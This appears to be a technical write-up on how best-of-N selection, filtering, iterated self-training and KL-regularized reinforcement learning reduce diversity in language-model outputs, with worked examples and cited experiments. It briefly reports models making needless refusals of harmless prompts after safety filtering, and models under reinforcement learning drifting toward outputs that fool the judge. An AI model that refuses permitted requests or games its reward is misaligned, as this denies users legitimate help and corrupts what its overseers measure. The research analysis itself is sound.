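| Four versions, one response each, all different | 1.616 |
| Four versions, one response each, nearly the same | 1.630 |
| Four versions, four responses each | 1.566 |

Four versions of a prompt with different responses were as good as one prompt with four responses. The researchers conclude that redundant prompts can replace extra responses only when they bring distinct answers. The figures support a weaker claim, because four versions with similar responses still captured about 80% of the improvement over a single pair. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the request in several wordings. The "similar" responses may also have differed quite a lot, since the dataset's design called for distinct approaches.

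This kind of redundancy can correct for chance but not for a judge's bias. If the judge selecting the responses gives pasta the highest scores, the selected responses to all 100 versions of the dinner question will probably suggest pasta. Amin and colleagues didn't test redundancy combined with selection by a judge.

### Losing whole prompts

Strict best-of-N keeps a response to every prompt, even if all N candidates are bad. Many pipelines therefore add a minimum score or check whether the answer is correct, and they drop a prompt if none of its responses pass. Dropping prompts reduces variety *between* prompts, which selection by rank largely preserves.

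If each response to a prompt passes with probability $p$, the prompt survives with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With N = 8, a prompt whose responses pass 90% of the time almost always stays in the dataset. A prompt with a 5% pass rate has a 34% chance of staying, and one with a 1% pass rate has an 8% chance. If a dataset starts with equal numbers of 90% and 5% prompts, the 5% prompts make up a quarter of those left. If the developer keeps every passing response instead of one per prompt, responses to these harder prompts make up 5% of the examples.

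The average pass rate is a poor guide to how many prompts will survive. In this example the average is 47.5% and a third of the prompts disappear, whereas more than 99% would survive if every prompt had that rate. Real pass rates are often this uneven. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct almost always solved about 40% of the problems in DeepMath, a mathematics dataset, and nearly always failed on another 18%.

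Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025), in *Aryabhata*, report how many prompts they lost while training a model for India's Joint Entrance Examination. They drew four solutions to each of about 130,000 mathematics questions and kept the solutions with the correct final answer:

| Correct solutions out of 4 | Questions | Solutions available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,470 | 0 |
| 1 | 9,647 | 9,647 |
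| 2 | 9,066 | 18,132 |
| 3 | 12,643 | 37,929 |
| 4 | 67,247 | 268,988 |

About 24% of the questions had no correct solution and dropped out of the fine-tuning data. Overall, 64% of the solutions were correct, so fewer than 2% of the questions would have dropped out if all had been equally hard. Questions that the model solved every time supplied 80% of the correct solutions. Rastogi and colleagues used only a tenth of the material from these questions, which by my arithmetic reduces its share to about 29%. They kept the unsolved questions for a later stage of reinforcement learning, so the final model did train on them.

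Other pipelines lose prompts in the same way. *LightReasoner* (2025) sampled one solution to each training problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and kept between 4,000 and 7,000 of them depending on the model, so the remaining dataset reflects what the base model could already do. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) removed questions that a model failed all eight times, because its training method needed a correct answer to compare with an incorrect one.

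Hard prompts can make up most of a dataset. In *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), 32,737 of 45,792 mathematics problems had at most one correct solution in four attempts. Some prompts that never get a correct answer may have an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer, and a filter can't distinguish these from hard prompts.

More attempts help keep hard prompts in the dataset. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives problems 2 attempts, then 10, then 100, with the later rounds concentrating on harder problems. A prompt with a 5% pass rate has a more than 99% chance of getting at least one passing response in 100 attempts. Extra attempts are safer with a threshold filter than with best-of-N, because the filter doesn't rank the responses that pass, so a larger pool doesn't strengthen any preference among them.

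Filtering with a safety judge is most likely to remove the prompts that the model handles worst. *GR-SAP* (2026) generated harmful requests and used a safety classifier to find the unsafe responses. Revising those responses and keeping them in the training data produced a safer model than leaving them out. The paper's explanation is that they are difficult cases near the boundary between safe and unsafe.

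Another remedy is to make safe responses more likely before filtering, but this can change which safe responses the dataset contains. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) note that a model may give few acceptable answers to harmful prompts, so they told the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then filtered its responses with a safety classifier. Filtering alone would preserve the relative shares of the safe answers, but the instruction can shift them, presumably towards refusals and away from answers that offer safe help. Needless refusals rose only slightly in the smallest Qwen3 model, from 5.2% to 6.4% of harmless test prompts, so this side effect may be small when the dataset also includes ordinary responses to harmless requests.

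## What happens when models are trained on selected outputs round after round?

A developer can train a model on its own best-of-N winners, draw new candidates from the trained model, select again and repeat. Each round selects from outputs that earlier rounds have narrowed, so selection pressure grows much faster than the number of rounds. Whether diversity eventually collapses depends mostly on how many responses share the judge's top score and whether each round includes data from outside the loop.

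### How rounds compound

Suppose each trained model reproduces the selected distribution exactly. If a share $F$ of the starting model's outputs score at or below some level, the best of N draws does so with probability $F^N$. That is also the next model's share, so selecting again gives $(F^N)^N = F^{N^2}$. After T rounds the share is

$$F^{N^T},$$

which is what a single round of best-of-$N^T$ would give. Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, use this equivalence to work out where repeated best-of-N ends up.

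Five rounds at N = 4 therefore match one round of best-of-1,024, although they take only 20 draws per prompt. The final model diverges from the starting model by 5.93 nats, but the divergences between successive models add up to only 3.18 nats. A developer who checks only single rounds will therefore underestimate the total divergence.

The table shows this for the dinners. The fourth column uses the omelette–curry–pasta order. The last column uses the earlier example in which pasta has a half-point advantage and the scores contain random errors.

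| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent N | KL divergence from start, nats | Effective modes, omelettes first | Pasta share, half-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.45 | 60% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 2.64 | 72% |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.62 | 79% |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 1.01 | 83% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 1.00 | 89% |

With omelettes first, variety rises in the first round and has almost gone by the third.

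Repetition also removes the protection that a small N gives. In one round of best-of-4, no response can become more than 4 times as likely, so a mode with a 1% share can reach at most 4%. After five rounds, the same mode can reach more than 99.99%. Even a single exact text that starts with a probability of one in a million, if it scores highest, reaches about 0.1% after five rounds and 65% after ten.

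Random errors in the scores protect variety less when they change each time the judge scores a response. The last column assumes the judge always gives a response the same score, errors included, so after a few rounds the surviving curries are ones the judge happens to overrate, and they compete well with the pastas. If the judge makes fresh errors every time, the curries don't have this advantage, and pasta reaches about 96% after five rounds.

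Ties still protect diversity. With the judge that passes 80% of recipes, the multiplier stays within the earlier limit of 1.25 for any number of rounds.

### Best-of-N distillation

A model that has learned the distribution of outputs selected by best-of-N gives best-of-N quality in one draw. Sessa and colleagues developed BOND (best-of-N distillation) to train such a model. The simplest way to imitate best-of-N is to fine-tune on the winners, which minimises the forward KL divergence, from the selected distribution to the model. This heavily penalises the model for missing anything that best-of-N returns. The backward divergence, from the model to the selected distribution, penalises the model for producing outputs that best-of-N rarely returns, but penalises omissions much less. Dropping a mode that makes up 30% of the selected outputs adds 0.36 nats to the backward divergence but makes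 the forward divergence infinite.

Sessa and colleagues warn that minimising the backward divergence can make entropy collapse, so the training method can lose variety that selection had kept. Their method, BOND, minimises a weighted average of the forward and backward divergences. In a summarisation test with N = 8, equal weights brought the model close to the best-of-N distribution on both measures.

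The iterated version of BOND trains the model to imitate best-of-N sampling from an "anchor", a copy of the model that the developer updates during training. In the same summarisation task, ordinary BOND with N = 4, 8 or 16 eventually stopped improving, sooner for smaller N. The iterated versions used best-of-2 or best-of-4 and kept raising the reward.

J-BOND, the practical form, needs only one response from the model and two from the anchor for each prompt. The anchor is a moving average of the model. A response gets a penalty of $\ln 16$ if it scores below both anchor responses and none otherwise. A response of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is $\ln 2$, which matches the ideal penalty of $-\ln F$ at $F = 0.5$. Google DeepMind used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and several related open models.

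During J-BOND training, divergence from the starting model grew roughly linearly. The compounding formula predicts this, since each further round of best-of-2 adds about $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Sessa and colleagues report reward and divergence but not diversity.

### Ferbach and colleagues' theorem

Image services such as Midjourney show four pictures for each request, and users pick one to enlarge. Some of the chosen pictures end up in public datasets, which developers may use to train the next generation of models. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study this loop mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*.

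They use a softened form of best-of-N. Out of K candidates, the user picks candidate $k$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{r(x_j)}}.$$

If one of four candidates scores 1 and the others score 0, the user picks it 48% of the time, whereas strict best-of-4 always picks it. If its lead is 5 points instead, the user picks it 98% of the time. As in best-of-N, one round can make an output at most K times as likely, where K is the number of candidates.

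When K is large, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r(x)}$ and rescales. After $t$ rounds the multiplier is $e^{t\,r(x)}$, so selection pressure grows linearly with the number of rounds. If one output scores 0.1 higher than another, 50 rounds multiply the odds in its favour by about 150. With strict best-of-N, the exponent is multiplied by N each round, so the pressure grows much faster.

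Ferbach and colleagues first prove that the average of $e^{r}$ rises every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the starting model can reach. The loop can therefore settle only when all the outputs have the same reward. They then prove that the model converges to the starting distribution restricted to outputs with reward $r_*$. The proof requires these outputs to have some probability at the start.

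Repeated rounds therefore never produce anything better than the starting model could already produce, and the top-scoring outputs keep their original relative shares. Yang and colleagues derive the same limit for strict best-of-N. In that limit, all passing answers remain in their original proportions to one another if the judge only passes or fails answers, but only one response per prompt remains if a reward model gives each response a different score.

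Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. In each round a model generated 50,000 pictures, and the researchers kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, the model produced almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. In a second test the reward was the classifier's confidence in *any* class. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier gave some classes higher confidence than others, and the shares of the ten classes became steadily more unequal.

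### Mixing in other data

The outcome changes if each round's training data also include samples from a fixed reference source, either human data or the original model. With a ratio of $\lambda$ selected examples to each reference example, the next model is

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\text{ref}} + \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,p_{\text{selected}}.$$

Every output then keeps at least a fraction $1/(1+\lambda)$ of its reference probability, however low its score. Suppose pasta always scores highest and half of each round's data come from the original model. Repeated best-of-4 settles at about 80% pasta, 15% curry and 5% omelettes. The effective number of modes falls from 2.45 to 1.85, whereas without the reference data it would fall to 1.

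Ferbach and colleagues prove that the reward still ends up above its starting level. They also prove a limit on the divergence from the reference,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) \le -\ln\big(1-\lambda(K-1)\big),$$

but only if $\lambda < 1/(K-1)$, which means that selected examples make up less than $1/K$ of the data. With four candidates that is under 25%. The limit is 0.41 nats if 10% of the data are selected and 1.39 nats if 20% are. In their CIFAR-10 test, a third of the data were selected, and the classes stayed roughly balanced while the reward rose. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) adds a proof that the mixed loop converges to a fixed point when the number of candidates is unlimited.

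Yang and colleagues mix the distributions by raising each to a power set by its weight and multiplying the results. This keeps the model near its starting point but, unlike averaging, doesn't guarantee each output a minimum probability. As the weight on the starting model shrinks, the distribution that repeated training converges to approaches the one reached without mixing.

### Two judges instead of one

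Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that a loop can keep some variety without outside data if it uses more than one judge. Each selection uses judge 1 with probability $q$ and judge 2 otherwise. With many candidates, selection by judge $i$ multiplies the probability of output $x$ by

$$w_i(x) = \frac{e^{r_i(x)}}{Z_i},$$

where $Z_i$ is the average of $e^{r_i}$ over the current model's outputs. A round that uses both judges multiplies it by the weighted average $q\,w_1(x) + (1-q)\,w_2(x)$. If judge 1's favourites become rare, $Z_1$ falls, so each of them gets a bigger boost whenever judge 1 is in charge. This is why neither group can crowd out the other.

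Falahati and colleagues prove that both groups survive under three conditions. The two judges' favourites must be separate groups that both exist at the start. All other outputs must lose probability every round. And each judge must clearly prefer its own group, or it will often reinforce the other judge's favourites, which they call leakage. In the simplest case, judge $i$ scores its own group $\Delta_i$ points above the other one, and the leakage is $\kappa_i = e^{-\Delta_i}$. Both groups survive if $\kappa_1 < q < 1-\kappa_2$, and the first group's share ends up between

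$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}.$$

If the loop uses both judges equally often, a gap of 2 points keeps the share between 42% and 58%, and a gap of 1 point keeps it between 21% and 79%. When the gap is below about 0.69 points, the theorem gives no guarantee, although both groups may still survive. As the gap grows, the share approaches $q$.

The theorem assumes a large pool of candidates. In a small pool, a rare group can shrink because it often has no candidate to select. Suppose each judge picks from its own group whenever the pool contains a member, and the first group's judge makes a fraction $q$ of the selections. If that group is rare, the chance that it appears among N candidates is about N times its share, so its share changes by a factor of about $qN$ each round. It recovers only if $q > 1/N$. If the judge makes 20% of the selections, its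 group shrinks by about a fifth each round with N = 4 and eventually disappears, but would grow with N = 8.

Selecting with two judges also loses much of the original variety. Each judge keeps narrowing the group of responses it selects, so two reward models without ties would eventually leave two responses per prompt. If a safety judge ranks refusals first and a helpfulness judge ranks full answers first, a compromise such as a safe partial answer can come second with both and gradually disappear. A score that multiplies safety by helpfulness, like OpenAI's, could rank it first.

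### Experiments with several judges

Falahati and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 loop from Ferbach and colleagues for 25 rounds with two judges, each rewarding a different class. If the judges were well separated, the two classes should end up with shares $q$ and $1-q$. The table compares the effective number of classes predicted from these shares with the number calculated from the reported entropy.

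| Share of selections by the first judge | Predicted classes | Measured classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.38 | 1.01 |
| 20% | 1.65 | 1.12 |
| 30% | 1.84 | 1.04 |
| 40% | 1.96 | 2.21 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 3.00 |

Diversity survived only when the judges had nearly equal influence; otherwise, almost all the pictures ended up in one class. Small candidate pools or a small gap between the judges' scores could explain this. Even so, a minority judge preserved much less diversity than the ideal case suggests. With equal judges, the measured number of classes exceeded two, so some pictures must still have belonged to other classes.

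Increasing the number of equally used judges from two to five raised the effective number of classes from 3.0 to 5.4. Each added judge directly rewarded a new class, which makes the increase less impressive. A more informative test used three general models of image quality as judges. Using one judge gave the worst quality and variety, using two did better, and using all three did best.

The researchers' most relevant experiment trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for 30 rounds. In each round, the model wrote 500 responses, a judge selected among them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the selected responses. One judge was a reward model for helpfulness. The other was Llama Guard 3 1B, which scored each response as one minus the estimated probability that the response was unsafe. The share of distinct two-word sequences ended near 0.60 when the judges alternated, compared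 with 0.47 to 0.49 with either judge alone. Selecting for helpfulness or safety alone reduced the other.

This is direct evidence that a safety judge can narrow the wording more when used alone than when alternated with a helpfulness judge. The evidence is weaker for content, which distinct word pairs don't measure. The comparison also lacks a loop with random selection, so it isn't clear how much of the loss came from the judges and how much from repeated fine-tuning.

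### How realistic are the assumptions?

Both theorems about selection assume each model learns the selected distribution exactly. Real fine-tuning moves a model only part of the way there, which usually delays the result without changing it. For example, if pasta always scores highest and each model moves only halfway from the old distribution to the selected one, pasta still reaches 98.7% after five rounds of best-of-4, compared with 97.4% after one round of exact learning.

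Restarting from the original weights may slow the loop further. *Break Step* (2026) does this in a study of open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In each generation, the model continues 4,200 prompts, a quality filter keeps 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model trains on them. Under the same procedure, StableLM models were among the fastest to lose variety in wording and SmolLM2-1.7B was the slowest, so the speed of the loss depends on the model as well as the filter.

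The theorems also assume that a model can represent any distribution. In Falahati and colleagues' first experiment, the model was a single bell curve for ten rounds and then a mixture of two, which it needed to represent two separate groups. A single bell curve would have had to cover the space between them. Language models are far more flexible, but the research on refusals found that training on one prompt affects answers to others. A habit that the judge rewards on some prompts can therefore spread to prompts where the judge would not have selected it.

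Finally, the judge may change. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward is the current model's own log-probability for a response, so responses that are already likely score higher, and this bias strengthens as the model narrows. In Ferbach and colleagues' loop with many candidates, this reward would square every probability in each round. Applied to whole dishes, it would raise pasta from 60% to 99.6% in three rounds, compared with 94% if the judge kept using the starting model's log-probabilities. A developer could also update a judge to discourage outputs that had become too common, but neither theorem covers that case.

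### Losing variety without a judge

A training set is finite, so rare outputs can disappear by chance. If 0.1% of a model's answers are of some unusual kind, a random sample of 500 answers contains none of them 61% of the time. A model that learned exactly from a sample without them would never produce that kind of answer again.

Common kinds of output are much less likely to disappear. With $n$ random examples per round, the chance that two outputs are of different kinds is multiplied by $1-1/n$ on average each round. This is a standard result from population genetics, where the process is called drift. With 500 examples, 30 rounds would reduce that chance by about 6%. Drift also has no consistent direction, so separate runs can end up keeping different kinds, whereas a judge pushes every run towards the same ones.

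Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, saw this kind of divergence. They trained a small GPT-style model on 10,000 logical expressions, sampled 10,000 new ones, trained a new model from scratch on those, and repeated the process. They did not use a judge. Of five runs that started with equal numbers of true and false expressions, two drifted towards true expressions, one drifted towards false ones, and two stayed balanced for all ten generations.

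In the main experiment, the model produced only one expression by generation 39. Chance alone can't explain this, because drift with 10,000 examples should reduce variety by only about 0.4% in that time. A likelier cause is the sampling temperature of 0.8, which can collapse a loop on its own by making probable tokens even more probable. It raises each token's probability to the power 1.25 before rescaling. If every model learned the result exactly, the power would reach 9.3 after ten generations.

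Keeping older data in the training set slowed the loss of diversity. When the set grew every generation and a tenth of the additions were fresh original data, diversity fell by 22% in 50 generations. When a quarter of the additions were fresh, it fell by about 11%. Each figure comes from a single run.

Larger datasets also help. In *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) retrained image models on their own outputs, starting from sets of 1,024 to 32,768 pictures. The entropy of the training data fell from round to round, and the models began to copy their training pictures instead of producing new ones. This happened later with larger sets.

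Fine-tuning alone can also make a model's outputs less varied. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) cites several studies in which post-training made responses much more alike, but post-training often includes optimisation against a judge. *No Model Required* (2026) describes a more relevant earlier study of repeated fine-tuning without reward-based selection. In that study, variety in sentence structure declined fastest and creative tasks were affected most.

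Using several models may slow these losses. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), researchers divided the generated data among separate copies of a small language model for ten rounds. A single model predicted text best in the first few rounds, but four models did best over all ten rounds. The study measured prediction accuracy, so output diversity may have changed differently.

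Researchers could isolate the judge's effect by running a second loop that picks one of the N candidates at random and keeps the temperature, number of examples and training steps the same. Drift and fine-tuning would affect both loops, so a consistent difference between them over several runs would come from the judge.

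## Does best-of-N lose more diversity than reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning probably loses more diversity than best-of-N at the settings developers normally use, mainly because it optimizes harder for high scores. Best-of-N can lose more when both methods optimize equally mildly, or when the judge's scores barely differ between answers. Experiments only partly support these claims, because few measure how varied best-of-N's winners are on a single prompt.

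### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the model would eventually concentrate on whatever scores highest, including nonsense that happens to fool the judge. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

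$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains that the penalty works like two extra rewards. One is for text that the starting model finds likely, which keeps the output fluent. The other is for text that the current model finds unlikely, which keeps it varied.

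The ideal solution is the starting distribution reweighted by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this equation for $r(y)$ and put the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Training can't change the first term, so the best it can do is bring the second to zero by making $\pi$ equal to $\pi^*$. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out that this holds only when training includes the penalty, and some training on problems with checkable answers omits it.

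A small $\beta$ makes the solution very sensitive to the reward. If one recipe scores a point higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

### Ranks and reward gaps

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them. Doubling every score has no effect on best-of-N, but it changes reinforcement learning's ideal solution as much as halving $\beta$ would. Best-of-N can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of N, whereas reinforcement learning has no fixed limit and can turn a one-in-a-million response into the usual one.

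However, best-of-N can gain less reward and lose more variety than reinforcement learning at about the same divergence from the starting model. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with variance 1. Multiplying that curve by $e^{r/\beta}$, as KL-regularized reinforcement learning does at its optimum, raises its mean by $1/\beta$ and leaves its variance unchanged. With $\beta = 0.6$, the average score rises by 1.67 and the distribution moves 1.39 nats from the starting model. Best-of-10 moves it almost exactly as far (1.40 nats), but the average rises by only 1.54 and the variance falls to 0.34.

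That advantage depends on there always being higher-scoring responses to move toward. If the scores are instead spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, both methods concentrate the responses near the maximum. At 1.40 nats, reinforcement learning keeps about 10% of the variance and best-of-10 keeps about 8%. The bell curve is also unrealistic at a low penalty. At $\beta = 0.1$, it predicts an average score 10 standard deviations above the old one, where a real model may have no responses.

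### When 80% of people prefer one answer

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show how strongly a low penalty can amplify a majority preference. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and 80% of people prefer the first. A reward model that fits these preferences under the Bradley–Terry assumption scores the first answer higher by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$. In the ideal solution, the odds in its favour are then

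$$e^{(\ln 4)/\beta} = 4^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the odds are 4 to 1, the same as people's preferences. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the odds are $4^{10}$ to 1, about a million to 1, so the answer that a fifth of people prefer falls to about 0.0001% of outputs.

Strict best-of-N with the same reward model returns the minority answer only if all N candidates give it, so that answer makes up 25% of outputs at N = 2, 6.25% at N = 4 and 0.0015% at N = 16. Best-of-N would need N = 20 to reduce the minority answer's share as much as reinforcement learning does at $\beta = 0.1$.

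The comparison reverses when people are almost evenly divided. Best-of-N treats a 51% majority exactly like an 80% majority, because the reward model ranks the first answer higher in both cases. The table shows the minority answer's share of the outputs:

| People preferring the first answer | Reinforcement learning, $\beta = 0.1$ | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 40% | 6.25% | 0.0015% |
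| 60% | 1.7% | 6.25% | 0.0015% |
| 80% | 0.0001% | 6.25% | 0.0015% |

Reinforcement learning at this penalty keeps more of the minority answer than best-of-4 does if the majority is smaller than about 57%, and more than best-of-16 does if the majority is smaller than about 75%. So best-of-N loses more diversity than reinforcement learning when people like the answers almost equally, but less when they clearly prefer one.

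Much of best-of-N's effect here comes from the fixed scores. Suppose the judge instead votes like a randomly chosen person, preferring the first answer 80% of the time. At N = 2, both candidates give the minority answer 25% of the time. The candidates differ another 50% of the time, and the minority answer wins 20% of those votes, so it makes up 35% of the outputs. If candidates compete in a knockout tournament with a new voter for each match, the minority answer's share falls to 21% with four candidates and 5% with sixteen.

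Whether a model should preserve the minority answer depends on why people disagree. If the two answers are political opinions or styles of story, a model that almost always gives the majority's choice misrepresents what people want, but if the 20% made mistakes, amplifying the majority's choice corrects them. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise.

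### How hard does each method push?

The 80/20 case suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning can exert as much pressure as best-of-N with a fairly large N. With rewards used in practice, the gap between the two methods can be much wider. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model to write code that draws pictures, and compared later checkpoints with best-of-N sampling from an early one. Extrapolating the trends, the researchers estimated that best-of-N would need between 1 million and 100 million candidates to match what training achieved within 1,000 steps. Earlier work in mathematics had estimated only 100 to 1,000 candidates.

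These figures measure reward, not diversity. Reinforcement learning can also teach a model things that best-of-N can't, so equal reward doesn't imply an equal loss of diversity. But *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) cites evidence that when reinforcement learning improves a model's first attempt, it usually reduces diversity.

### Is the training objective built to collapse?

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the lost diversity, which sounds odd, since removing it from the formula would make the preference for the top answer stronger still. Their point is that one weight controls two different things. The penalty can be split as

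$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)].$$

The first term rewards variety, and the second rewards staying close to text that is likely under the starting model. A developer who lowers $\beta$ to let the model improve also lowers the reward for variety.

They therefore gave the entropy term its own weight, $\alpha$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the 80/20 preference produces 80/20 outputs. They tested this on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and it has the same ideal solution. Ordinary DPO produced repetitive text. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor, the model often reused the same name and relationship to the patient. Raising only the entropy weight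 made the answers more varied, though quality eventually fell. The preference data stayed the same, so it can't fully explain the lost variety.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, make a more general argument. For any two responses, the ideal solution satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

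If the rewards differ and $\beta$ is low, the exponential dominates and the response with the higher reward gets nearly all the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low $\beta$. At that value, a reward gap of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by 22,000. If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the starting model's ratio remains. A correct solution that starts 100 times rarer than another is still 100 times rarer after training, whatever the value of $\beta$. In both cases, even a perfectly trained model can give mostly one kind of answer, because that distribution maximizes the objective.

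The exponential part of this argument is the only part that distinguishes reinforcement learning from best-of-N. Both methods keep the base model's ratio among tied responses, so neither makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common correct answer with the same score.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target by raising the rewards of good but rare responses. The increase can be small. If one recipe has a 10% starting share and an equally good one has 60%, adding $\beta \ln 6$ to the first recipe's reward makes them equally common. That is 0.18 points at $\beta = 0.1$. In their experiments on language models and on a model that designs molecules, raising rewards this way increased diversity without reducing quality.

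*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that KL and entropy terms prevent mode collapse. It proves that the ideal solution gives every output a probability above zero if the starting model does. The proof is correct, but it rules out only the most extreme collapse, in which an output's probability falls to zero. In the 80/20 case, the minority answer also keeps a probability above zero, yet a user would have to ask about a million times to see it once.

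*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards lower diversity to the aim of maximising average reward, and treats the penalty as only counteracting it. That fits the formula better than attributing the pressure to the penalty. If the only aim is a high average, giving a response that scores even slightly below the best never helps.

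Researchers also disagree about how much the direction of the divergence matters. Standard training minimises the backward divergence (usually called reverse KL), which penalises missing modes only lightly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse to this light penalty and recommends an approximation to the forward divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues argue against this kind of view, saying that the strength of the penalty and the size of the reward gaps matter more, and that swapping the penalty's direction also changes the target. The direction probably does matter when a model falls short of a varied target. But if the target gives the minority answer a probability of 0.0001%, a model that matches the target will still almost never give that answer.

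### When training departs from the ideal

In practice, reinforcement learning follows gradients for a limited time, which can lose variety even where the ideal solution wouldn't. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a maths problem are correct and use algebra, 30% are correct and use a diagram, and 10% are wrong. The judge gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0. Best-of-2 cuts the wrong answers to 1% and keeps the two-to-one ratio of algebra to diagrams, at 66% and 33%.

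Now suppose training uses the basic gradient of the average reward, with no penalty and with one adjustable number for each kind of answer. Each step raises the number for a correct kind in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so algebra gains more than diagrams. When wrong answers are down to 1%, algebra has reached 79% and diagrams have fallen to 20%, even though the judge gives both the same score. A language model has billions of shared parameters instead of three numbers, and developers use more elaborate update rules, so the effect could be much larger or smaller.

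Training can also lose less diversity than the ideal solution would, for example if a developer stops long before the model reaches that solution. RLHF Book's lecture adds that a model learning from its own samples tends to find solutions close to where it started, even without a penalty.

### Kirk and colleagues' comparison

In the best-known experiment on this question, from 2023, Kirk and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train LLaMA 7B, an early open model, to reproduce human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They then used one reward model both to pick the best of 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and to train that model further by reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.05$.

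Across prompts, best-of-16's summaries were about as diverse in wording and meaning as the fine-tuned model's, or more so, while those from reinforcement learning were less diverse. Both methods used the same reward model, so its preferences alone can't explain the difference. Weak selection doesn't explain best-of-16's diversity either, because GPT-4 rated its summaries better than those from reinforcement learning.

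Per-prompt diversity is more important for judging collapse, and here the evidence is much thinner. The main per-prompt results cover only reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. The final version of the paper, from 2024, also plots best-of-N's per-prompt diversity against its win rate, but prints no values. The results for OPT, an older family of models, do come with figures. These are for the largest OPT model, with N = 64:

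| Diversity | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-prompt, wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | – |
| Per-prompt, meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | – |
| Cross-prompt, wording | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cross-prompt, meaning | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Reinforcement learning removed most of the variety among summaries of the same post but hardly changed the cross-prompt diversity figures. Best-of-N's cross-prompt figures are therefore weak evidence of how it affected variety among repeated answers to the same prompt. They were also slightly below those of the other two models here, so the favourable LLaMA result doesn't hold everywhere.

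A later test has the same weakness. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) divided the number of different words by the total number of words across a whole set of answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Best-of-2 raised this ratio from 0.100 to 0.103 with one watermarking method and from 0.103 to 0.106 with another. Because the test used only two candidates and measured only vocabulary, it could easily have missed a loss of variety among answers to the same prompt.

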